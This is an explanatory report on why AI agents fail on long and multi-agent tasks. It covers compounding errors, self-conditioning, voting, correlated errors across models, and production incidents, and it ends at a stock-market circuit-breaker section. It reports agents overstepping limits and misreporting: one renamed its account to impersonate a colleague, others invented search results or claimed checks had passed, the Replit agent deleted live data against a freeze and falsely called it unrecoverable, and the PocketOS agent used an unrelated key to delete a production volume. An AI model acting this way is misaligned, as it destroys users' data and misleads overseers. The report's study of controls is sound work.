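When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the task length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the length. The same gain in accuracy therefore adds far more steps when a model is already accurate. Going from 98% to 98.1% adds about two steps, while going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds nearly 350. Both gains would look equally small on a test of single steps, which is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests make progress look slower than it is.

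METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a person needs for it. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* quotes its results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025. The model had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people 59 minutes and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the task length at which the best models succeed 50% of the time had been doubling about every 207 days, and the length at which they succeed 80% of the time about every 204. At that pace, the 50% length would have grown from 59 minutes to about eight hours by December 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the newest models may be ahead of it.

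METR did not have enough data to measure task lengths reliably at success rates as high as 95%. This is a serious gap, because few employers would give a day's work to an agent that fails half the time. If Ord's original model of these results were right, an agent that succeeds on 59-minute tasks 50% of the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 51 seconds.

### Mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes

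The formula assumes that p is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that separates carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge because the researchers chose the words and provided the list.

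Most models made almost no mistakes in the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the end of turn 15 without a mistake, which implies an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per turn. The models were nearly perfect at only looking up numbers or only adding two numbers, but had difficulty keeping track of the total while doing both.

Accuracy could have dropped because the context grew longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was fully correct, but their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models coped better with a long context, but their own errors still made them less accurate.

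Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An earlier mistake therefore did not make the next sum harder, but it still made another mistake more likely. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it happens because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

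Self-conditioning can add many mistakes to a long run. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and every mistake in the record adds another percentage point. After 100 steps the expected number of mistakes is 1.7, compared with 1 at a constant rate. After 300 steps it is about 19, compared with 3. The chance of a run with no mistakes is the same in both cases, because the rate rises only after the first mistake, so all the additional mistakes occur in runs that already contain one.

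Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible explanation is that their training rewards getting the task right more than continuing the text. Another is that the harness removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Earlier mistakes no longer made new ones more likely, but they remained uncorrected, since a model that adds correctly to a wrong total still gets a wrong total.

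Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their reasoning, even very large models could not manage more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula applies, these results correspond to step accuracies of about 99.8%, 99.95% and 99.99%.

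Other remedies worked less well. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped some of them at first, but the checks filled up the context and contained mistakes. Showing the model only the last few turns improved accuracy, but this suits only tasks where old information stops mattering.

Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, so the researchers also read descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic tests. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. In one example, an agent kept repeating a search that had already failed. They call this a rough estimate because it is often debatable whether a given step in such tasks was wrong.

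### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas showed that a fairly weak model could complete more than a million dependent steps if the system around it corrected errors at each one. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the 20 discs used in the paper required 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six discs but almost always failed with more.

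Each move went to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini. The call contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, not a long record of the model's earlier work. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call.

For every move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw out answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers.

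The mathematics of this vote comes from the gambler's ruin, a classic problem about two players who bet until one runs out of money. In the worst case, all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If each vote is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution.

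| Lead required | Perfect solution if 99% of votes are right | Perfect solution if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| 2 votes | Practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | Over 99.99% |

At 99.9% accuracy, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote allows a task nearly a thousand times as long. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, and the total cost grows in proportion to n × ln(n). The Hanoi run needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues chose a small model because it was the cheapest way to complete the whole task among the commercial models they compared, even though others made fewer mistakes. They estimate that this saved thousands of dollars.

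The system solved the puzzle without error, but the task suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and had already divided the work into tiny steps. Each step had one right answer, so a program could count matching votes. In most office work, two good answers rarely match word for word, and someone first has to work out the steps.

Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a step 60% of the time, collecting more votes makes that answer more likely to win. Errors on the same step must also be largely independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step failed both times, which suggested that they were. But in the full run, before the system threw out suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. One step needed 18 rounds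 of voting. A few steps were harder for the model for no obvious reason, and an error on just one of them can ruin a million-step chain.

### An agent that keeps its own record

The Hanoi system avoided long contexts. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether one agent could carry exact information through a long task by itself. The task was to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. It takes 64 rounds of arithmetic on four large numbers, and one wrong digit early on makes the result wrong. The agent, which ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from each call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, it would have succeeded about 14% of the time.

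With one provider of the model, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of them (62%) got it right. Another 71 runs produced no code because they got stuck in loops, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers had abandoned. Pai and Xian leave these out, but a user would count most of them as failures. Including them all lowers the success rate to 20%. The implied accuracy per call is 99.75% for the 62% success rate and 99.2% for the 20% rate, so a small difference in accuracy per call again separates a fairly useful agent from a poor one.

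Success depended on keeping the model's reasoning from earlier turns in the context. When the harness removed it, runs usually collapsed within the first 12 to 24 calls, and moving the same text elsewhere in the context did not help. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning. The difference may lie in how developers trained each model to use its notes. In the running-total task, the last answer also contained everything the model needed to continue. A harness that clears old text to stop mistakes from spreading may also remove the agent's working memory.

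In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the tools with a second copy of the model that did the arithmetic, and took a majority vote among three answers. The copy often corrected its own errors while reasoning, and voting removed most of the rest. Most failures came from the agent that kept the record. Some of these were not random, since seven of the longer failed runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 and none of the successful runs did. If several copies of a model tend to skip the same rounds, they may outvote a copy that gets them right.

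### Testing the model of independent errors

Ord's 2025 analysis of METR's data seemed to support the simple model. In survival analysis, the *hazard* is the chance of failing in the next moment after getting that far. If an agent's hazard is constant, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% task length is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of all one-day tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord found that such curves fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curves did. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering.

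If the hazard were constant, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across its models, METR found that the 80% length was only 17% to 25% of the 50% length. The models therefore failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant hazard would predict. Ord's later view that the hazard falls as a task goes on fits this pattern better.

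The same pattern can arise when the hazard is constant within every task but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half the tasks of each length have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours. The agent will succeed at 73% of 30-minute tasks. With a single constant hazard, that rate would imply 8% success on four-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 36% because nearly all the successes come from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and it is why Zhao could prove that success curves cannot settle the question.

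Zhao's alternative is to run the same task more than once. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at one-hour tasks should be as likely as succeeding once at two-hour tasks, provided the mix of difficulty is the same. In one release of METR's data, five leading models succeeded twice at one-hour tasks more often than they succeeded once at two-hour tasks. That suggests the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. It could also mean that the time people need is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. In a newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, so it is still unclear whether the hazard rises or falls during a task.

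The repeated runs give clearer evidence that failure depends partly on the task. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when METR ran a model on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying is therefore less useful than an agent's average success rate suggests. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt, it will fail three times in a row only one time in eight. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half has the same average, but retrying the failed tasks doesn't help.

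Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened tasks in a controlled way and collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As they added subtasks, success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then collapsed. If errors were independent, success rates would instead fall from the start, with each added step removing the same fraction of the remaining successes. Part of the sudden drop may come from measuring length in subtasks, since one more subtask can add several steps. The collapse also came at very different points, early for websites and later for operating systems and databases, so no single number of steps marks the limit of what an agent can do.

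Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model", a baseline for comparing results rather than an established law. Their main counterexample is Vending-Bench, which has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some, for example by getting stuck in a loop, and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to the context filling up.

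Self-conditioning could produce this split between good runs and disastrous ones, though Vending-Bench does not prove that it did. For anyone relying on such an agent, the worst runs and how soon someone stops them matter more than the average. An agent that earns $100 in nine runs out of ten and loses $2,000 in the tenth loses $110 per run on average, although it usually looks successful.

### Where errors enter, and what could catch them

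*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was and then use it to start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For its remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. No step required the agent to check whether the message had reached the right person. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's name, because that change was in the company's system.

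The researchers then had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs in full and trace each failure to its origin. Most of the runs came from groups of agents working together. In the main collection, half the errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. The most common kind, at 42%, was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information to make the right one. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran, and 11% began with a result an agent misread or ignored.

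In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent noted that distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents or tools raised an alarm in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan that still relied on the false belief, so it took different steps but ended up in the same loop.

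This sounds worse than it is, because the study includes only runs that failed. An agent that corrected its mistake would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The findings show what uncorrected errors look like, but not how often agents correct their mistakes. People also need to check Claude's judgements. In 59% of the runs where human labellers had marked a decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin within one step of it.

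For each run, Claude also judged which controls could have detected the error and reached the part of the system it affected.

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the files or websites themselves | 43% |
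| A rule that ends runs that have stopped making progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Automated tests | 21% |

Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the percentages estimate how many failures each control might address, not how many it would prevent. They still suggest which controls to try first. Many developers save an agent's state at intervals so that it can go back after a failure, but going back would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the agent would probably have repeated it. Like a second human reviewer, a judge adds little unless it looks at information the agent did not use.

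The agents did not cause every failure. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the researchers' software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labellers nevertheless blamed 21 of these failures on an agent other than the one whose request the filter blocked.

Wang, Bai and colleagues also used a language model to classify failures, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 40. They found that 72.5% of the failures arose while the agent was carrying out the task, through bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment or earlier mistakes that it built on. The other 27.5% came from weaknesses in the agent's design, such as limited memory. In one example, a user told an agent never to touch the payments tables in a database. Much later, the agent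 proposed deleting an index on those tables, although the instruction was still in its context. A permission setting that blocked changes to those tables would have helped, but a bigger context wouldn't have.

Another remedy is to give the model fewer steps. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared three ways of turning questions about program code into database searches. The best method had the model fill in a short form, which ordinary software converted into a search. With one of the larger models, this gave the right result 58% of the time, compared with 43% when the model wrote the search itself and 25% when an agent chose its own tools over several steps. The agent also used about eight times as much text. The models were older open ones and the test had only 20 questions, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best agents. But the principle holds for any model that makes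 mistakes, as long as programmers know in advance what the form has to cover.

### Must long outputs fail?

In March 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes each token based on the ones before it. LeCun applied the product rule to this process. He argued that if every token has the same independent chance of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Sinha and colleagues use this argument as the starting point for their formula.

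The argument is valid, and better models alone do not refute it. GPT-5's 2,176 additions are what the formula predicts for a step accuracy of 99.99%, and a task of 100,000 steps would still almost certainly fail at that accuracy. The argument's weak point is its assumption that nothing corrects mistakes. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong and a check catches and repairs 90% of the mistakes before the next step. The effective error rate drops to 0.1%, and the number of steps the agent has an even chance of completing rises from 69 to about 690. Voting reduced errors much further in the Tower of Hanoi. Any fixed voting rule still leaves a tiny chance of error at each step, so a long enough task would eventually fail, but requiring a slightly larger lead in the vote restores the odds and takes little extra computation.

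Models also recover from errors without voting. In Pai and Xian's experiment, the copy that did the arithmetic often corrected its own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents had sometimes corrected the mistake that human labellers considered decisive, and that the run had failed because of a different one. These cases show that a single error is not always final, although neither study measured how often agents recover.

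The assumption of independent errors can fail in either direction. When a model reads back its own errors without reasoning or outside checks, self-conditioning makes later mistakes more likely, so LeCun's argument is too optimistic in that case. Shared errors, such as the skipped rounds in the MD5 runs, limit what voting can correct. How long an agent can work reliably therefore depends less on the length of its output than on whether each step has a check whose errors are independent of the model's. Programmers often have such checks because they can run the code. An agent that writes a market forecast or a legal opinion may get no comparable signal until someone has acted on its work.

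## Errors passed between agents and into live systems

An agent that reviews its own work often repeats its mistakes, so many developers divide the work among several agents. One may plan, another search the web, a third write code and a fourth review the result. Each agent has its own context and receives information about the others' work only through messages or shared files. A second agent may notice a mistake that the first missed, but it often gets a conclusion without the evidence behind it, which makes a false statement harder to question.

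### How agents are connected

Developers mostly arrange agents in four ways. Independent agents each attempt the task, and a final step combines their answers. In a chain, each agent works on the previous one's output. A coordinator splits the task, hands the parts to workers and assembles what they return. In an open discussion, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own, for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree.

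Suppose a research agent looks up a company's revenue and reports $40 million, which is the figure for the wrong year. In a chain, the next agent uses that figure to calculate a profit margin, and a third recommends buying the shares because of the margin. The recommendation doesn't mention the year, so a reader can't see the mistake. A coordinator might send the figure to three worker agents, whose reports would then agree because they all used it. In a discussion, an agent that had found the right figure might drop it to reach agreement. Agents that work independently can't pass the mistake to each other, but nobody corrects them unless the final step compares their answers.

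Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs to their origins. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one group of 59 runs, a manager agent assembled a team of experts for each question. About 20% of these runs failed at the start because the manager passed on a garbled or different task, so the experts never saw the real question. Other agents flagged the mistake in only three of the 95 runs. More often, the agent that had made the mistake or its coordinator flagged it.

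### A failed login, step by step

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied transcripts from seven popular systems. In one transcript, set in a simulation of everyday apps, a supervisor agent needed some contact information and told a phone agent to log in with the user's email address. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and the login failed. It reported the failure to the supervisor without mentioning what it had read about usernames. The supervisor didn't ask what kind of username was required, and the task failed after more unsuccessful login attempts.

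The first error was the supervisor's assumption about the username. It went uncorrected because the phone agent followed the instruction even though the documentation contradicted it, and then left the fact the supervisor needed out of its report. One more sentence in that report would probably have saved the task. An error message from the app that included the expected format might also have worked, without relying on either agent to report the problem. In another transcript, a planning agent mistook example output for the result of a real test and concluded that the test had passed.

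Six experts worked out a list of 14 failure types, in three classes, from a smaller set of transcripts. Cemri and colleagues then applied the list to 1,642 transcripts, using a language model for most of the labelling.

| Class of failure | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Withholding information, not asking for clarification, acting against one's own reasoning |
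| Verification | 24% | Stopping too early, checking too little, approving a wrong result |

Only about a third of the failures are classed as problems between agents, and some of those, such as acting against one's own reasoning, can also happen to an agent working alone. Better communication would not prevent most of the failures. Verification failures are the smallest class, but a good final check could also catch many errors from the other two. One team of agents wrote a chess program that did not enforce the rules of chess, and the team's reviewer approved the code after superficial checks.

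The labels describe what went wrong but are less useful for finding the cause. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 of their runs "incorrect verification" and traced them to five kinds of cause, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 inventions and six garbled handovers. A reviewer would have had to check something different for each kind, such as the source of a claimed fact or the user's original request.

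### How much each arrangement amplifies errors

The most-cited figures on error amplification come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations of model, agent arrangement and type of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

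They define amplification in two ways. *Task-level* amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. If a single agent fails on 50% of tasks and a team on 60%, the factor is 1.2. *Trace-level* amplification is an estimate, based on the text the agents produce, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The table gives averages over all six task types, and its last column is calculated from the average success rates.

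| Arrangement | Success rate | Rounds of work | Trace-level amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Open discussion | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator with workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator, with workers also talking to each other | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

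Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the averages in the table imply even less. The 17.2 figure does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as many tasks, which would be impossible here because the single agents already failed more than half. Kim and colleagues also found that trace-level amplification did not significantly predict performance by itself once they controlled for other measures of coordination.

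The result for independent agents also depends on how the researchers combined the answers. They joined the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, to isolate the effect of working in parallel. The figure is therefore weak evidence about systems that vote, such as the one that solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Having agents review each other's work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to check. A coordinator was especially good at keeping agents from forgetting earlier facts, which happened in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But when agents could talk to each other as well as to the coordinator, they passed wrong numbers around, and rounding and unit mistakes rose to 26.4%, compared with 20.9% to 24.1% for single agents.

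### When more agents help

The average hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

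Financial analysis gained the most because it splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Open discussion also helped a little with web research, raising success from 32% to 35%, and with office tasks, from 63% to 66%.

In Minecraft, a building game, each planning step by contrast changes what the next one can do. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Messages between the agents used up budget the team needed for the task.

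Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task used to test it, though each result came from only 20 tasks. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models exceed 45% on more tasks, so fewer tasks should now benefit from a team if the rule still holds. A company that gives every agent a full budget might still see gains that the study's fixed budget prevented.

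*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a chain, which Kim and colleagues did not. The study used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in five arrangements to forecast 100 questions from a betting market. It scored the forecasts by the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The chain, in which one agent researched, the next analysed and the last made the forecast, did best at 0.153. Independent agents scored 0.159, a coordinator 0.162 and a debate 0.170. Agents that had to keep going until they nearly agreed did worst, at 0.181. The market's prices scored 0.152.

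The chain's success is surprising, because a later agent may have no way to recover from a bad start. The study had predicted that everything would depend on the first agent, and it attributes the good result to that agent doing its job adequately. It did not test what happens when the first agent fails. The differences between arrangements are also uncertain, since no pair differed significantly in the standard test. The study estimates that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that forced agreement is worse. The difference in cost was clearer, at $0.36 per question for the chain and $0.10 for the independent agents.

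Forcing agents to agree is plausibly a bad approach, though. If three agents begin with forecasts of 30%, 60% and 70% and talk until all say 60%, their agreement looks like strong evidence even though they have no new information about the question. A person who sees only the final number also misses a useful warning, which is that the agents had disagreed.

### Whether models from different makers make the same mistakes

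Three copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Having another company's model do the checking helps less if the two models are often wrong about the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often this happens across more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

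Suppose a worker model gets 10% of such questions wrong, a second model answers the same questions, and a person looks into every disagreement. If the second model is also wrong 10% of the time, independently of the first, and picks wrong answers at random, the two will share a wrong answer on about 0.33% of questions. If the second model is instead wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they will share a wrong answer on 3% of questions, nine times as many. The check still removes 70% of the first model's mistakes, but a company that assumed independence would expect 97%.

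In June 2026, *Hallucination Cascade*, by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, reported a more encouraging result. They ran 500 chains that mixed models from three makers (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B) on questions in ten fields. Software split every answer into single claims and scored how poorly known facts supported them, from 0 for full support to 1 for none. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, meaning that unsupported claims became less common along the chain. The paper divides the last score by the first to get an "amplification factor" of 0.644. This isn't comparable with the factors of 4.4 to 17.2, which measure extra work.

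Accuracy nevertheless fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Later agents may have removed or softened some true claims along with the doubtful ones. Every agent also saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so it could start again if those answers looked wrong. Many real chains lack this advantage. In the login case, for example, the supervisor never saw the app's documentation. There were also no matching chains built from a single model, so the improvement could have come from giving any model a second look, with the mix of makers adding little.

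Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research, some with models from several makers. Mixed teams under a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the strong model. In open discussion they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. Variety is therefore a poor reason to add a much weaker model, and it can't make up for missing information. If a message contains a wrong username, a reviewing model from another company that reads the same message will often accept it too, whereas a copy of the original model with access to the app's documentation could spot the error.

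### Two deleted databases

Most of these experiments took place in closed test environments. None of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined affected an outside system. But coding agents often have access to *production* systems, the ones real customers use, and some have destroyed data there.

Published cases can show how this happens but not how often. Nobody publishes the number of sessions with access to live data, so a reader can't tell whether ten deletions occurred in 10,000 sessions, which would be an alarming rate, or in 100 million, which would be a very low one. Companies that quietly restore a backup have little reason to report the accident, and dramatic losses attract far more attention than minor ones. The two cases below are known mainly because the customers described them in public.

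In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. According to the agent's later explanation, some database queries came back empty, and it assumed something was wrong with the database. It then ran a command that changes a database's structure, wiping the live records of about 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

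If the agent's explanation is right, its first wrong inference came from the empty queries. But the agent wrote that explanation later, when Lemkin asked what had happened, and a language model can produce a convincing account of its own behaviour that doesn't match the real cause. The agent's access to the live database is easier to establish. Replit did not yet separate that database from the one used for development, so the agent could write to it directly. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, so nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent said the deletion took seconds.

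The agent then made a second serious mistake by telling Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. The false statement passed from an agent to a person, who could test it against the system. The agent had earlier invented data and misreported test results, so Lemkin had good reason to doubt it.

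Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development and production databases automatically and said it would add a mode that lets the agent plan and discuss but not change anything. The separation would very probably have protected the live records, since the same command would have affected only a development copy. This safeguard works even if the agent misreads an empty query or ignores an instruction.

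The April 2026 accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was faster and harder to undo. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in *staging*, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the production database, but the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

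The agent made the request with a key it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also be used to delete storage. Railway's interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane, so nobody had a realistic chance to step in.

Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so the request that deleted the volume also deleted them. Crane's latest separate copy was three months old. While PocketOS worked from that copy, its customers had to reconstruct recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data within days.

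Railway then changed the interface to delay deletions, as its website already did. This gives customers time to notice a mistake, whoever made it. If the key had really been limited to web addresses, the request would have failed and only the original problem in staging would have remained.

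## Circuit breakers

The agents at Replit and PocketOS did their damage in seconds, too fast for a person to step in. A circuit breaker acts without waiting for anyone to notice a fault. US stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, the year after the Dow fell more than 22% in one day, so there is a long record to judge them by.

### How the US halts work

Anyone designing a halt has to decide what to measure, where to set the limit, how long to stop, how to restart, and who does what in the meantime. Market-wide halts in US stock trading depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. According to the SEC's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% limits can each halt trading only once a day, according to a New York Stock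 Exchange filing that the SEC (2021) published.

*Critical Market Crashes* explains that brokers can use a halt to contact clients for new instructions or more money. Trading firms can also use the time to check their data and reset their programs. Each stock then reopens with an auction, in which the exchange gathers buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price. The five-second futures pause of May 2010 also ended with an auction.

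A separate rule, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), limits how fast the prices of single stocks can move. Software averages a stock's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average, and exchanges must prevent trades outside the band. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, and for smaller ones it is usually 10%. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's stock with an average price of $25.00, which has a band from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. If buyers take the shares offered at that price before the countdown ends, or sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

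In 2025, only 10,763 of the 97,195 countdowns, or 11%, led to a pause. The 15-second wait therefore filters out most false alarms, which was also the purpose of the one-second wait in Uber's software. But checking an alarm is much safer if the harm can't grow in the meantime. A stock can't trade below its band during the countdown, whereas Uber's car kept moving towards the woman while the software checked.

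Because the band moves with the price, it does not catch a slow fall. If a stock drops by 1% a minute, its five-minute average stays within about 4% of the current price, so the stock could lose 10% in ten minutes without triggering a pause. The market-wide rule measures from a fixed starting point, so it catches slow falls, but only when the whole index drops.

The single-stock rule did not change substantially in 2025. The main change in 2026 is for overnight trading, which US exchanges are introducing on the night of 6 December, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider, fixed bands between 9 pm and 4 am. For most stocks, the lower limit is 20% below the day's closing price or the last sale as of 7:45 pm, whichever is lower, and the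 upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. A stock that closed at $25 and last sold for $24 could trade between $19.20 and $30.

A stock that reaches its overnight limit does not pause automatically. Its home exchange can halt it, but any halt lasts for the rest of the night. The SEC reasons that this lets the stock reopen when more people are trading. Trading through brokers and banks at night made up only 0.8% of US volume in the second quarter of 2026, so a stock that paused for five minutes at 2 am might reopen with no more buyers than before.

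### The record from 2015 to 2026

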